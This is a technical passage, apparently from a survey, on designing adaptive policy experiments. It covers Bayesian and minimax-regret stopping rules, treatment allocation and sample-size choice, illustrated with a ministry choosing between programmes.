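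Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, showed that for any adaptive rule that eventually finds the best treatment, there are problems with three treatments on which the chance of a wrong choice falls at no more than about 85% of the rate achieved by Glynn and Juneja's ideal fixed shares. With six treatments the figure is 66%. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, had proved a similar result for normally distributed outcomes, but only for about 380 billion treatments or more.

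Goldberger's construction also shows that no rule can always match the original theorem's weaker benchmark, in which the best treatment always gets half the participants. In problem A, treatment 2 is the best and treatment 1 is its only close rival. In problem B, treatment 3 is the best and the other two are about equally far behind. Unlucky results can make either problem look like one in which treatment 1 is the best, and a rule must then assign treatments the same way in both. To make errors as rare as claimed in the theorem, it would have to give everyone treatment 1 or 2 in problem A and give a sixth of participants treatment 3 in problem B. These shares add up to 7/6, so on at least one of the problems the rule can reach only about 6/7 of the claimed rate.

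The corrected theorem keeps the results about the shares but replaces the claim about regret with one about the posterior probability that a treatment other than the truly best one is best. Under exploration sampling, this probability shrinks exponentially, and no rule that gives half the participants the best treatment can make it shrink faster. Kasy and Sautmann also prove that posterior expected policy regret, which averages over the possible success rates given the data collected, never exceeds this probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the posterior bound rather than the frequentist claim.

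The posterior result is useful to a Bayesian ministry because it concerns the beliefs on which the ministry will base its decision. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how often the whole procedure would fail. The simulations address that question, since they measure regret over repeated experiments with fixed success rates, and the error in the proof doesn't affect them. But they cover only three sets of success rates.

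A planner who wants a frequentist guarantee can use a simpler design that drops the worst-performing treatment at checkpoints fixed in advance. *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials* (Imbens, Qin and Wager, 2025) finds that, with three or more treatments, some of these designs beat an equal split throughout, judged by how fast the chance of a wrong choice falls in large experiments. For three programmes and 1,000 people, one such design splits the first 750 equally, drops the programme with the worst results and divides the remaining 250 between the other two. With two treatments, there is nothing to drop until the end, so the design is an equal split.

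### Choosing an amount instead of a treatment

Many policies vary continuously. A ministry that pays a cash grant, for example, must decide how large to make it and can't test every possible amount as a separate treatment. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (Higbee, 2026) extends the approach to such policies. The planner has data from a first wave and a statistical model that predicts welfare under untested policies, and must design a second wave that will lead to the best final policy.

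Backward induction is infeasible because the planner would need to specify the best policy for every dataset the second wave might produce. Higbee makes two approximations. The first replaces each wave's data with a normally distributed estimate of the model's parameters, so choosing a design means choosing how precise each estimate will be. The second treats welfare near the best policy as quadratic.

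With a single policy, such as the size of a grant, and no binding budget limit, the quadratic curve gives a simple formula. Let h be the curvature of welfare at its peak. If the planner misjudges the marginal effect of a larger grant by e, the chosen grant is wrong by e/h and the welfare loss is e²/(2h). Expected regret is therefore

variance of the estimated marginal effect ÷ (2h).

The second wave should make that variance as small as possible, even if it leaves other parameters poorly estimated. An experiment designed to measure the grant's average effect might test quite different amounts. The formula also shows that regret falls in proportion to 1/n, as the variance does, whereas in a choice among a few separate treatments with fixed shares it falls exponentially. Regret falls more slowly here because a planner choosing an amount can get closer to the best one but will almost never choose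 it exactly.

Higbee proves that the method achieves the lowest possible regret in the limit as both waves grow large. The planner doesn't need to specify a prior, because a large first wave makes the prior's influence negligible. But the method does rely on the model to predict the effects of policies outside the data.

Higbee applied it to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. The planner uses a first wave of Progresa data to design a second wave, then sets attendance subsidies to maximise the graduation rate. Compared with the original design, the new one reduced estimated regret by as much as 70%, which corresponds to graduation rates about 1.5 percentage points higher. These are model predictions, since nobody has run the second wave.

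## Deciding when to stop with a prior

The assignment rules so far take the length of the experiment as given. A Bayesian planner who also chooses the length should continue if some plan for collecting more data has an expected benefit to the roll-out greater than its expected cost, and stop otherwise. Statisticians call this expected benefit the value of information. More data have a benefit only when they change which programme the ministry picks.

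Suppose the ministry has narrowed its choice to two programmes, A and B, with success rates near 50%. It will roll out one of them to 100,000 people. In deciding when to stop the experiment, it considers those people's outcomes and the cost of fieldwork, but not the outcomes of the experiment's participants. Each wave assigns 200 people to each programme, and all the results of one wave arrive before the next begins.

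### What one more wave is worth

The gap is A's success rate minus B's. The ministry's current belief about the gap is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If m is positive, a ministry that stops now rolls out A. If it runs another wave, the posterior mean changes. If the new mean is still positive, the ministry rolls out A anyway, so the wave hasn't changed its decision. If the new mean is negative, say −0.01, the ministry switches to B and expects 0.01 more successes per person than with A.

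The ministry can't know the new mean in advance, but it can work out how far the mean is likely to move. The expected movement is zero, because a ministry that expected its estimate to rise should have raised it already. Chernoff and Petkau (1979), in *Sequential Medical Trials Involving Paired Data*, use the fact that the variance of the movement equals the fall in the posterior variance. If s is the standard deviation of the movement, then

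s² = v − v′, where 1/v′ = 1/v + 1/w.

The symbol v′ is the posterior variance after the wave, and w is the sampling variance of the difference between the wave's two observed success rates.

Let z = |m|/s, the number of standard deviations the mean must move before the ministry changes its mind. The gain per person is s(u − z) if the mean moves u standard deviations towards the other programme and u is larger than z, and zero otherwise. Averaging over the normal distribution of u, and multiplying by the M people in the roll-out, gives

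expected gain from the wave = M × s × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The ministry's prior for the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, so v = 0.0025. Near a 50% success rate, each outcome has a variance of 0.25, so w = 2 × 0.25/200, which is also 0.0025. The first wave therefore halves the variance to 0.00125, and s = √0.00125, or 0.0354. Since z is zero, the expected gain is 100,000 × 0.0354 × 0.399, or about 1,400 successes. If the ministry knew the gap exactly, the expected gain would be 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.399, or about 2,000, so a single wave of 400 people achieves about 70% of the possible gain.

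Now suppose 108 of the 200 people on A succeed and 92 of the 200 on B. The observed gap is 0.08, and the prior and the data have equal weight, so the posterior mean is 0.04. A second wave would reduce the variance from 0.00125 to 0.00083, which makes s = 0.0204 and z = 1.96. The expected gain is 100,000 × 0.0204 × 0.0095, or about 19 successes. The value of a second wave depends heavily on how close the results for A and B were in the first.

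| Posterior mean after the first wave | Expected gain from a second wave |
|---|---|
| 0 | 814 |
| 0.01 | 410 |
| 0.02 | 177 |
| 0.03 | 64 |
| 0.04 | 19 |
| 0.06 | 1 |

If following up one participant costs as much as 0.06 successes are worth, a wave costs as much as 24 successes. By this calculation, the ministry should run a second wave if the posterior mean is below about 0.038 and otherwise stop. At a posterior mean of 0.04, it would stop even though the probability that A is better is only 87%. Under a rule requiring 95%, it would continue, although most of the remaining doubt concerns gaps too small to matter much or errors that another wave is unlikely to reveal.

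### Looking further than one wave ahead

The one-wave calculation can still lead an experimenter to stop too soon. With a posterior mean of 0.04, the information from one more wave is expected to gain 19 successes, but running the wave is expected to lose 24. Two more waves together are expected to gain 58 and lose 48. Doubling the data triples the gain because one wave seldom reverses A's lead. The mean would have to move by 1.96 standard deviations with one wave, compared with 1.6 with two.

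The ministry can do better by running the second wave only if the first brings the posterior mean below about 0.025, which happens 23% of the time. This plan has a net value of about 26 successes, compared with 10 for committing to both waves in advance and a loss of 5 for running only one. The three-trial example solved earlier by backward induction was similar, in that it took two results to change the decision.

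Checking every fixed number of further waves therefore improves on looking one wave ahead, but it leaves out the option of stopping partway. Colin Begg and Cyrus Mehta studied such a rule in 1978 for medical trials in which patients enter in pairs. Chernoff and Petkau found that this rule stops much earlier than the optimal one, especially when few data have come in, and so leads to the wrong treatment more often.

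Backward induction is easy for two programmes with a normal prior, because the posterior variance depends only on how many people have taken part. The state is therefore the posterior mean m and the number of waves completed. The ministry sets a maximum number of waves and lays out a grid of possible posterior means. At each point, stopping is worth M × |m|/2, the expected gain from rolling out the leader instead of picking a programme at random. The gain per person is |m|/2 because a random pick would choose the leader half the time. The value of continuing is the average of the values one wave later, weighted by the normal distribution of the change in the posterior mean, minus the cost of the wave.

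The stopping boundary is the set of points where stopping and continuing have equal value. With 20 waves and 1,000 grid points per wave, there are only 20,000 states to consider.

### Two known success rates

The oldest solutions concern a simpler problem, in which the ministry knows both success rates but not which programme has which. Suppose one programme has a rate of 52% and the other 48%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. People enrol in pairs, one on each programme. A pair in which A's participant succeeds and B's fails is (0.52 × 0.52)/(0.48 × 0.48), or 1.174, times as likely if A is the better programme. A pair with two successes or two failures is equally likely either way. The odds that A is better are therefore 1.174 to the power of A's lead (A's successes minus B's). A lead of 20 gives odds of about 25 to 1, regardless of whether it came from 200 pairs or 2,000.

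Wald's test stops when such a likelihood ratio leaves a fixed interval. Investigators set the ends of the interval from the error rates they consider tolerable (Araman and Caldentey, 2021, *Diffusion Approximations for a Class of Sequential Testing Problems*). For an error rate of 5% in each direction, the odds must reach 19 to 1, which here means a lead of 19 successes.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started instead from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of sampling. They characterised the best rule very generally and solved it explicitly for two actions and a constant cost per observation. The ministry's case shows how the costs determine the boundary. Rolling out the wrong programme loses 100,000 × 0.04, or 4,000 successes, and each pair costs 0.12. If the ministry stops at a lead of L in either direction,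 the probability of error is e = 1/(1 + 1.174^L). The better programme's lead grows by 0.04 per pair on average, so the trial lasts L(1 − 2e)/0.04 pairs on average. The total expected loss is

4,000 × e + 0.12 × L(1 − 2e)/0.04,

which is smallest at L = 33. The ministry then chooses the wrong programme 0.5% of the time and needs 817 pairs on average. A trial of fixed length with the same error rate would need about 2,070.

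The boundary stays at 33 throughout. If the lead falls back to zero after 2,000 pairs, the odds are even again and the ministry is back where it started, apart from the money it has spent. The rule is therefore wasteful if the ministry is wrong about the gap. If both programmes have a success rate of 50%, the choice between them makes no difference, yet the trial lasts about 2,180 pairs on average, longer than for any other gap.

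### Why the boundary narrows under a normal prior

A ministry that doesn't know the size of the gap should interpret a long tie differently from one that knows it. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) study someone choosing between two options, with independent normal priors for their values and a constant cost of time. They prove that it is best to stop once the difference between the posterior means exceeds a threshold that falls steadily towards zero over time.

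As data accumulate, a small observed gap becomes evidence that the true gap is small, so the wrong choice would be only slightly worse than the right one. The posterior variance also falls, so the next observation moves the posterior mean less and is less likely to change the decision. Neither is true early in the trial, so a tie at that stage is a good reason to continue.

There is no exact formula for the threshold, but Fudenberg and colleagues adapt an approximation from work by John Bather in 1962:

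threshold ≈ 1 / [2cα² × (1/σ² + t/α²)²].

Here t is the number of pairs so far, α² is the variance of an outcome, σ² is the prior variance of each programme's success rate, and c is the cost of a pair divided by the number of people in the roll-out. For the ministry, α² = 0.25, σ² = 0.00125 and c = 0.0000012. After 10,000 pairs the threshold is 0.001, equivalent to a lead of about 10 successes. After 20,000 pairs it is equivalent to a lead of about 5. The two-rate rule would still require a lead of 33.

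The approximation is reliable only late in a trial. After 200 pairs it gives the ministry a threshold of 0.65, which is far too high, because at a posterior mean of only 0.08 the expected loss from a wrong choice is already 14 successes, less than the cost of a wave. The ministry needs the grid calculation for the early part of the trial.

With a constant threshold, the probability of a correct choice is the same whenever the trial stops, but a falling threshold makes it depend on the stopping time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under the normal prior, trials that stop early are more likely to end in the right choice, on average over the prior. This is because large differences between treatments show up quickly, so the trials that run long are mostly those where the treatments are similarly effective. A ministry should therefore not assume that a long trial has produced a more trustworthy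 winner than a short one.

All this depends on the cost of an observation staying constant. Fudenberg and colleagues show that any finite boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs over time. For example, the boundary could rise if participants become much cheaper to recruit as the trial goes on.

### A fixed number of people to treat

In medicine, the drawback of continuing a trial is often that more participants get the worse treatment. In 1963 the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed a model for this case in a review of Peter Armitage's book on sequential trials. Of N patients in all, the first 2n enter the trial in n pairs, and the remaining N − 2n get whichever treatment looks better. The model ignores the expense of making observations and counts the outcomes of all N patients.

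The expected loss at the moment of stopping has a simple form. Let y be the posterior mean of the gap, taken as positive, and let r be the expected loss per person from choosing the wrong treatment. The expected size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is y + 2r. In each pair one patient got the worse treatment, so the trial has lost n(y + 2r), and the roll-out will lose (N − 2n)r. The sum is

ny + Nr.

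With a flat prior, y is the observed difference in success rates, so ny is the leading treatment's lead in successes.

A short argument leads from here to Anscombe's rule. Suppose the doctors wait for the lead to grow by one more success. That adds 1 to the first term, because each further pair adds the gap to the lead and loses the same amount among patients. It also raises y by 1/n, which lowers r by (1 − Φ(z))/n, where z is y divided by its posterior standard deviation. The second term therefore falls by N(1 − Φ(z))/n. Waiting is worthwhile while this fall is larger than 1, so the doctors should stop as soon as

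1 − Φ(z) ≤ n/N.

The left side is the posterior probability that the leading treatment is the worse one. The argument is approximate because it leaves out the extra pairs needed to build up the lead.

Chernoff and Petkau computed the exact boundary. They replaced the separate observations with a continuous random process, which turned the stopping problem into a heat-flow equation with an unknown boundary. A single table then covers every combination of prior, outcome variance and population size. The comparison below applies the table to 10,000 people, a flat prior and success rates near 50%.

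| Pairs so far | Anscombe: stop if the chance of error is below | Lead needed | Exact: stop if the chance of error is below | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 13 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 200 | 2.0% | 21 | 3.5% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 29 | 12.8% | 26 |
| 2,000 | 20.0% | 27 | 21.1% | 26 |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 12 | 35.6% | 17 |

After 200 pairs, for instance, Anscombe's rule stops if one treatment has 110 successes and the other 89. Both rules allow a much higher chance of error as the trial goes on, because fewer people remain to benefit from a better choice. Anscombe's rule is slightly too slow to stop at first and slightly too quick near the end, but it performs well. In the cases that Chernoff and Petkau tabulated, the optimal rule's expected loss was between 94% and 100% of the loss under Anscombe's. A planner without a computer programme to hand therefore loses little by using Anscombe's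 simple rule.

Also in 1963, Theodore Colton worked out the best trial when doctors must fix its length in advance. His formula, as Chernoff and Petkau restate it for a prior with mean zero, is algebraically the same as the one Feit and Berman published for website tests in 2018.

The best fixed trial has about 573 pairs if there are 10,000 people, success rates are near 50% and the prior for the gap between those rates has a standard deviation of 0.05. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (2017) sets out a more general version of this calculation, in which outcomes need not be normal and planners can value the results of trial patients and later patients differently.

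The advantage of stopping early grows with the population. Splitting all N people evenly and never choosing a treatment gives an expected loss proportional to N. The loss grows like √N under the best fixed trial and like (log N)² under the optimal stopping rule. Going from 10,000 people to a million would multiply the three losses by roughly 100, 10 and 2.25.

Armitage replied to Anscombe that doctors have a duty to give each patient the treatment they currently believe is best, and that the model ignores this. Chernoff and Petkau suggest adding a penalty for every patient who gets a treatment that looks inferior, in proportion to how inferior it looks. They also consider the case where N is not known precisely, and cite calculations for related problems in which this uncertainty mattered little.

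### Choosing whom to sample as well as when to stop

So far each wave has split people equally. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2019) prove in *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* that, with two treatments and a normal prior, a planner can often find the best split without also solving for when the trial will end.

Suppose the ministry knows programme B fairly well from past years and has a prior standard deviation of 0.02 for its success rate. Programme A is new, with a prior standard deviation of 0.05. If the outcome variance is 0.25, the prior for B contains as much information as 625 observations and the prior for A as much as 100. In a trial of 300 people, the posterior variance of the gap is lowest when all 300 get A. In a trial of 1,000, the first 525 should get A, so that the ministry has as much information about A as about B, and the other 475 should be split equally. Since both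 plans start with A, the ministry can assign the first 525 people to A and alternate between the programmes after that. It will then have the most precise possible estimate of the gap whenever it stops.

Liang and colleagues show that a plan with this property is best for every stopping rule, including rules that depend on the results. The results never affect the assignment. Adusumilli points out that when the two treatments have different outcome variances, the final constant split is the Neyman allocation. In practice a ministry would still randomise some people to B from the start, because the calculation assumes that past results for B apply to today's jobseekers.

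Araman and Caldentey find a similar separation in a setting where the planner has two hypotheses and many experiments to choose from, each of which reveals very little. The best experiment is the one that moves the planner's beliefs the most, whatever the stopping rule. Their example is a company that asks website visitors to vote on products before deciding which to launch.

The result of Liang and colleagues does not extend to choosing among three or more treatments. The choice between two treatments depends only on the gap between them, but with three or more, results that make one comparison more precise may not improve another, and which comparison matters depends on the results so far. The ministry can still value a single wave by simulation. It draws a set of success rates from the posterior, simulates a wave with the planned split, updates the posterior and records the highest posterior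 mean. The expected gain per person is the average of that number over many repetitions, minus the highest posterior mean today. Like the formula for two programmes, this method has the weakness of considering only one wave ahead.

### Learning the stopping rule by computer

When the state is too complicated for a grid, researchers now approximate the value of continuing numerically. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat choosing each experiment and deciding when to stop as one problem with a maximum number of steps. They prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, the best rule is to stop when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing.

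They contrast this with fixed thresholds, such as stopping once the posterior variance or the accumulated reward reaches a set level. In one illustration, the threshold is a reward of 1.8. One simulated run reaches it after a single experiment, so it stops and misses larger rewards later. Another never reaches it, so it continues after its reward has peaked.

Cheng and Huan's method fits one function that selects the next experiment and another that estimates the value of continuing, and improves both over many simulated experiments. If the early estimates of the value of continuing are too low, the simulations stop almost at once and never produce the data that would correct the estimates. Cheng and Huan therefore force the simulations to continue at first, then gradually allow them to stop.

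Their reward is the information gained about the unknown quantities, less the cost of the experiments. A ministry should instead use expected successes in the roll-out as the reward. Learning that both programmes work 5 points better than expected is a large gain in information, but it doesn't help the ministry choose between them.

Medical researchers have applied the same principle with a reward closer to the ministry's. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (2025) describes a design by Stephen Chick and colleagues that randomises patients between two treatments and uses dynamic programming to decide when to stop recruiting. The decision depends on the current estimate of the new treatment's benefit net of its cost, the number of patients with known outcomes, the cost of running the trial and the cost of switching treatments. The design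 can save money only if outcomes arrive during recruitment.

### How much the prior matters

The ministry's prior standard deviation of 0.05 was a judgement. The next table repeats the two-wave example with other values, each time assuming an observed gap of 0.08 in the first wave.

| Prior standard deviation of the gap | Gain from the first wave | Posterior mean after it | Gain from a second wave |
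|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 78 | 0.003 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 296 | 0.011 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 1,410 | 0.040 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 3,568 | 0.064 | 17 |

The value of the first wave varies by a factor of 45, so the prior has a large effect on whether an expensive trial is worth starting. The value of the second varies much less, and at a cost of 24 successes a ministry looking one wave ahead would stop in every row. The decision is the same in every row partly by luck, because if the first wave had ended in a tie, a second would be worth 75 successes under the narrowest prior and 1,189 under the widest.

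Records of similar schemes can give a reasonably good estimate of the prior's standard deviation, but its shape is harder to check and can matter more. Suppose A and B are exactly level after 2,000 pairs. Under the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, another wave of 200 pairs is worth about 170 successes, compared with 1,400 at the start. Under the prior that allows only a gap of 0.04 in one direction or the other, the wave is worth about 1,150, the same as at the start. If later waves also came out level, the difference between the two values would grow, because the second prior gives a small gap zero probability and no amount of data can change that.

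Adusumilli shows that the least favourable prior for minimax regret has only two possible gaps. A planner who guards against the worst case therefore also ends up with a constant boundary, even though few ministries would choose such a prior to describe what they believe.

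## Deciding when to stop without a trusted prior

A ministry with no records from similar schemes has little basis for the prior that a Bayesian stopping rule needs. Adusumilli derives a rule for this situation, assuming a planner who must choose between two treatments, pays a constant cost per observation and wants to minimise worst-case regret.

Let C be the cost of one observation divided by the number of people in the roll-out. If following up one jobseeker costs as much as 0.1 successes are worth, and 100,000 people will get the chosen programme, C is one in a million. Regret per person in the roll-out is then

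gap × chance of choosing the worse programme + C × average number of observations.

### A game against nature

Adusumilli treats the problem as a game between the planner and an imaginary opponent called nature. The planner chooses how to assign people, when to stop and which treatment to roll out. Nature chooses a prior for the two treatments' mean outcomes to make the planner's expected regret as large as possible. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice. The planner's equilibrium choice is the minimax-regret plan, and nature's is the least-favourable prior.

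Very large gaps are easy to detect and tiny ones hardly matter, so the worst case is a gap in between, with each treatment equally likely to be the better one. When C is one millionth and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, that gap is 1.38 percentage points. The success rates might be 50.7% for A and 49.3% for B, or the reverse.

If the standard deviations differ, nature shifts each treatment's mean in proportion to its standard deviation. Suppose the outcome is weekly earnings, with a standard deviation of $300 under A and $100 under B. In one case, A's mean is $6 above some common level and B's is $2 below it. In the other, A's is $6 below and B's is $2 above. A's mean differs by $12 between the two cases and B's by $4, and each difference is 0.04 of that treatment's standard deviation. One more observation is therefore equally informative about which case holds, whichever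 treatment the person gets and whatever the results so far.

Under this prior, all assignment rules perform equally well, so the planner only has to decide when to stop. With two known possibilities and a constant cost, the best rule is to stop at a fixed threshold, as in Wald's test.

### Why only Neyman allocation survives

The planner must still choose the split carefully, because nature could switch to a different prior if the split left an opening. Adusumilli's rule measures the evidence by adding up the outcomes on each treatment, dividing each total by that treatment's standard deviation and subtracting one from the other. If a share w of people get A, each new participant moves this measure by an average of

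w × (A's mean)/σ₁ − (1 − w) × (B's mean)/σ₀.

Under Neyman allocation, w is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₀), and the expression becomes the gap divided by σ₁ + σ₀. The evidence then depends only on the gap, so raising or lowering both means together cannot make the worst case worse.

Under any split other than Neyman allocation, nature can shift the evidence by changing both means by the same amount. In the earnings example, Neyman allocation gives A to three-quarters of participants. If both means rise by $60 under that split, the terms for A and B each rise by 0.15 and cancel. Under an equal split, the term for A rises by 0.1 and the term for B by 0.3, so the evidence moves towards B by 0.2 per person, even if A is slightly better. Nature can make this shift arbitrarily large, so worst-case regret is infinite.

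A planner could avoid this problem by keeping the equal split and comparing plain averages. But with n observations in total, the difference between the averages has a variance of 2(σ₁² + σ₀²)/n under an equal split and (σ₁ + σ₀)²/n under Neyman allocation. In the earnings example, the equal split needs 25% more people for the same precision.

The minimax assignment rule therefore does not change with the results or the cost of sampling. Adusumilli proves that the same split is optimal when the planner must fix the number of observations in advance. For yes/no outcomes with similar success rates, the standard deviations are almost equal, so the ministry can assign half the participants to each programme. Adusumilli (2023), in *Optimal tests following sequential experiments*, notes that sequential procedures typically use an equal split even when the standard deviations differ.

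### The stopping threshold

The planner stops as soon as

observations × difference in average outcomes ≥ (σ₁ + σ₀) × 0.536 × ((σ₁ + σ₀)/(2C))^(1/3),

and rolls out the treatment with the higher average. Observations on both treatments count towards the total. The constant 0.536 comes from solving the game numerically and is the same for every problem.

With σ₁ = σ₀ = 0.5 and C at one in a million, the right side is 0.536 × 500,000^(1/3), or about 42.6. The ministry stops after about 850 observations if the observed gap stays at 5 percentage points, and after about 430 if it stays at 10. With an equal split, the left side is twice the difference in successes between the two programmes, so the ministry can stop when one programme is 22 successes ahead.

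Adusumilli also gives formulas for how the rule performs at any true gap. If T is the threshold and g the gap,

chance of a wrong choice = 1 / (1 + e^(2gT/(σ₁ + σ₀)²)),

average number of observations = (T/g) × (1 − 2 × chance of a wrong choice).

The table applies them to a roll-out of 100,000 people. Losses are measured in successes and include the cost of sampling. The last column shows a trial of 1,933 people, which has the lowest worst-case loss of any fixed-length trial.

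| True gap | Chance of a wrong choice | Average observations | Total loss | Total loss, fixed trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no wrong choice | 1,812 | 181 | 193 |
| 1 point | 29.9% | 1,710 | 470 | 523 |
| 1.38 points | 23.5% | 1,628 | 489 | 569 |
| 2 points | 15.4% | 1,473 | 455 | 572 |
| 3 points | 7.2% | 1,214 | 338 | 474 |
| 5 points | 1.4% | 828 | 153 | 263 |
| 10 points | 0.02% | 426 | 45 | 193 |

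The stopping rule does better than the fixed trial in every row. At the least-favourable gap, a fixed trial would need about 2,717 people to match the stopping rule's 23.5% error rate, so the rule uses 40% fewer observations. Adusumilli shows that this percentage is the same for all costs and standard deviations. The gain in welfare is smaller. The stopping rule's loss peaks at 489 successes, 16% below the fixed trial's peak of about 580.

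### Why the error rate is so high

The rule picks the worse programme almost a quarter of the time when the gap is 1.38 percentage points. That error rate can be reasonable, because a wrong choice at that gap loses 1,383 successes among 100,000 people and detecting such a small gap reliably takes a large sample.

If the ministry insisted on a 5% error rate at that gap, it would have to raise the threshold from 42.6 to about 106, and the trial would average about 6,900 observations. The ministry would lose an average of 692 successes to sampling and 69 to the remaining errors, for a total of 761. Picking a programme at random without a trial would lose only 692 on average.

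The 23.5% figure doesn't depend on C, because the least-favourable gap shrinks as C falls. If C falls by a factor of eight, the threshold doubles, the least-favourable gap halves, and the average trial at that gap becomes four times as long. In the worst case, wrong choices always account for two-thirds of the regret and sampling costs for one-third.

The rule can be wasteful when the programmes are equally good. In that case it takes 1,812 observations on average and has about a 4% chance of needing more than 5,000, because its threshold never falls, unlike the Bayesian threshold under a normal prior. The minimax rule can also require more evidence than the Bayesian rule early on. In the earlier Bayesian example, where C was 0.0000006, the first 400 people produced an observed gap of 8 points. The ministry would continue under the minimax rule, because 400 × 0.08 is 32 and the threshold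 is about 50.5.

### How well the approximation holds

Adusumilli solves the game for information that arrives continuously in tiny, normally distributed amounts. The results apply to real trials as an approximation that improves as C approaches zero. Assuming a small C is reasonable for many large programmes. Adusumilli cites an estimate that late-stage drug trials cost a median of about $41,000 per patient, but the results can affect the treatment of millions of people. In this approximation, the size of the trial should grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population.

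Adusumilli tested the rule in simulations of a website choosing between two layouts, where about 40% of visitors leave the site from the page. The regret was close to the theoretical value even in the smallest case, where C was about 1 in 32,000 and the average trial at the least-favourable gap had only about 160 visitors. Regret varied a lot between simulated trials, and a few had very large losses. The approximation should be rougher at larger values of C, such as 1 in 10,000, because a lead of five successes would then be enough to stop.

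Planners also have to estimate the standard deviations. Adusumilli suggests splitting an initial group equally between the two arms, estimating σ₁ and σ₀ from the results, and then applying the rule with those estimates while keeping the early data. In the simulations, this group was 5% of a reference sample size, with a minimum of 50 people. The theory does not account for any loss in performance from using estimates, and Adusumilli acknowledges that it is too coarse to measure this loss.

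Errors in the inputs to the stopping threshold probably matter little. By Adusumilli's regret formula, overestimating or underestimating both standard deviations by 10% raises worst-case regret by less than 2%, and getting C wrong by a factor of two raises it by about 5 or 6%.

The effect on the split is less clear. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) examines whether the gain from moving closer to Neyman allocation outweighs the loss from having to estimate the standard deviations during the experiment. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) proves that, with no pilot data, an equal split is the only minimax-regret choice for a planner who will set the shares once. With just two pilot observations per treatment, a planner can reduce worst-case regret by sometimes departing from an equal split. The issue hardly arises for yes/no outcomes, because treatments with similar success rates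 have similar standard deviations.

How the ministry randomises matters more. Adusumilli found that assigning each person by an independent draw performed poorly, because the share of people given each treatment drifts too far from its target. With 1,000 people and success rates near 50%, this drift adds as much variance to the lead in successes as the outcomes do. The ministry can avoid it by enrolling people in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which member of each pair gets A.

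If results arrive in waves, the ministry can check the same threshold after each wave. Adusumilli shows that this comes close to the best possible worst-case regret when there are many waves. Neyman allocation stops being optimal if one treatment costs more to sample than the other, and a cost that changes over time could lead to a very different stopping rule.

The restriction to two treatments is more serious. A ministry with three programmes could use exploration sampling to narrow them to two and then apply the stopping rule, but the minimax guarantee would not cover the chance of dropping the best programme in the first stage.

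### One more study or a decision now

Often the planner has finished one study and must decide whether to commission another. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, solve this two-stage version exactly. They note that applying the continuous-time rule at the end of each stage does not give the exact minimax solution.

Under their rule, the planner divides the estimated effect by its standard error and decides at once if the result is far enough from zero in either direction. Otherwise, the planner pays for the follow-up, combines the two estimates according to their precision, and adopts the policy if the combined estimate is positive. The threshold for deciding at once depends on the follow-up's cost and precision.

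The conventional threshold of 1.96 is appropriate only if follow-up studies are very cheap. If the follow-up is as precise as the first study, 1.96 is optimal when the follow-up's cost per person in the roll-out is 0.15% of the first study's standard error. If the ministry's first trial had 1,000 people, its standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. For a roll-out to 100,000 people, 1.96 would then be optimal if a second trial of the same size cost the equivalent of about 5 successes. If each interview costs the equivalent of 0.1 successes, the second trial would cost 100, so the ministry should act on weaker evidence than 1.96 requires.

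Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest that researchers report the A-value, the follow-up cost at which the planner would be indifferent between stopping and running the follow-up. Researchers can calculate it from just the estimate and its standard error. For a given p-value and an equally precise follow-up, halving the standard error halves the A-value, because the effects that remain in doubt are smaller.

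Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, the median break-even cost of a follow-up was about $3,500, assuming a $10 million roll-out. The mean was $310,000 because a few programmes had very uncertain effects. If each follow-up cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one.

### Choosing a fixed size without a power calculation

Some planners can neither stop early nor run a second study, so they must choose one sample size in advance. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, argue that these planners should enrol enough people to keep expected policy regret below some tolerance ε, whatever the true success rates are, instead of using power calculations.

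The next table gives their sample sizes, in people per treatment, for two treatments with yes/no outcomes. The second column is for a planner who adopts whichever treatment has the higher average outcome. The third is for a planner who adopts a new treatment only if a one-sided test is significant at the 5% level. The fourth gives the sample size at which the same test has 80% power to detect a gap of ε.

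| Tolerance ε | Higher average | Significance test | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 145 | 3,488 | 30,912 |
| 3 points | 17 | 382 | 3,434 |
| 5 points | 6 | 138 | 1,236 |
| 10 points | 2 | 33 | 309 |
| 15 points | 1 | 16 | 137 |

The test often rejects a treatment that is better, so its worst expected loss is about five times that of simply choosing the treatment with the higher average in a trial of the same size. Because these losses shrink only with the square root of the sample size, the test needs about 24 times as many people to match that rule's worst expected loss.

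Power also does not show how large the expected loss could be. A trial with 309 people per treatment has 80% power to detect a gap of 10 points, so the expected loss at that gap is 0.20 × 10, or 2 points. The expected loss is largest, at 3.4 points, when the gap is smaller and the test misses it more often.

Setting ε to the smallest difference that matters to clinicians, as Manski and Tetenov suggest, is too lenient. A study of blood-pressure drugs set that difference at 15 points. In a two-drug trial, one patient per treatment would be enough to meet that tolerance. Few doctors would accept an average loss that large just because it is the smallest difference they would call important. A planner who knows the cost of sampling does not need to choose a tolerance. The fixed trial of 1,933 people above balances that cost against worst-case policy regret, which it limits to about 0.4 points.

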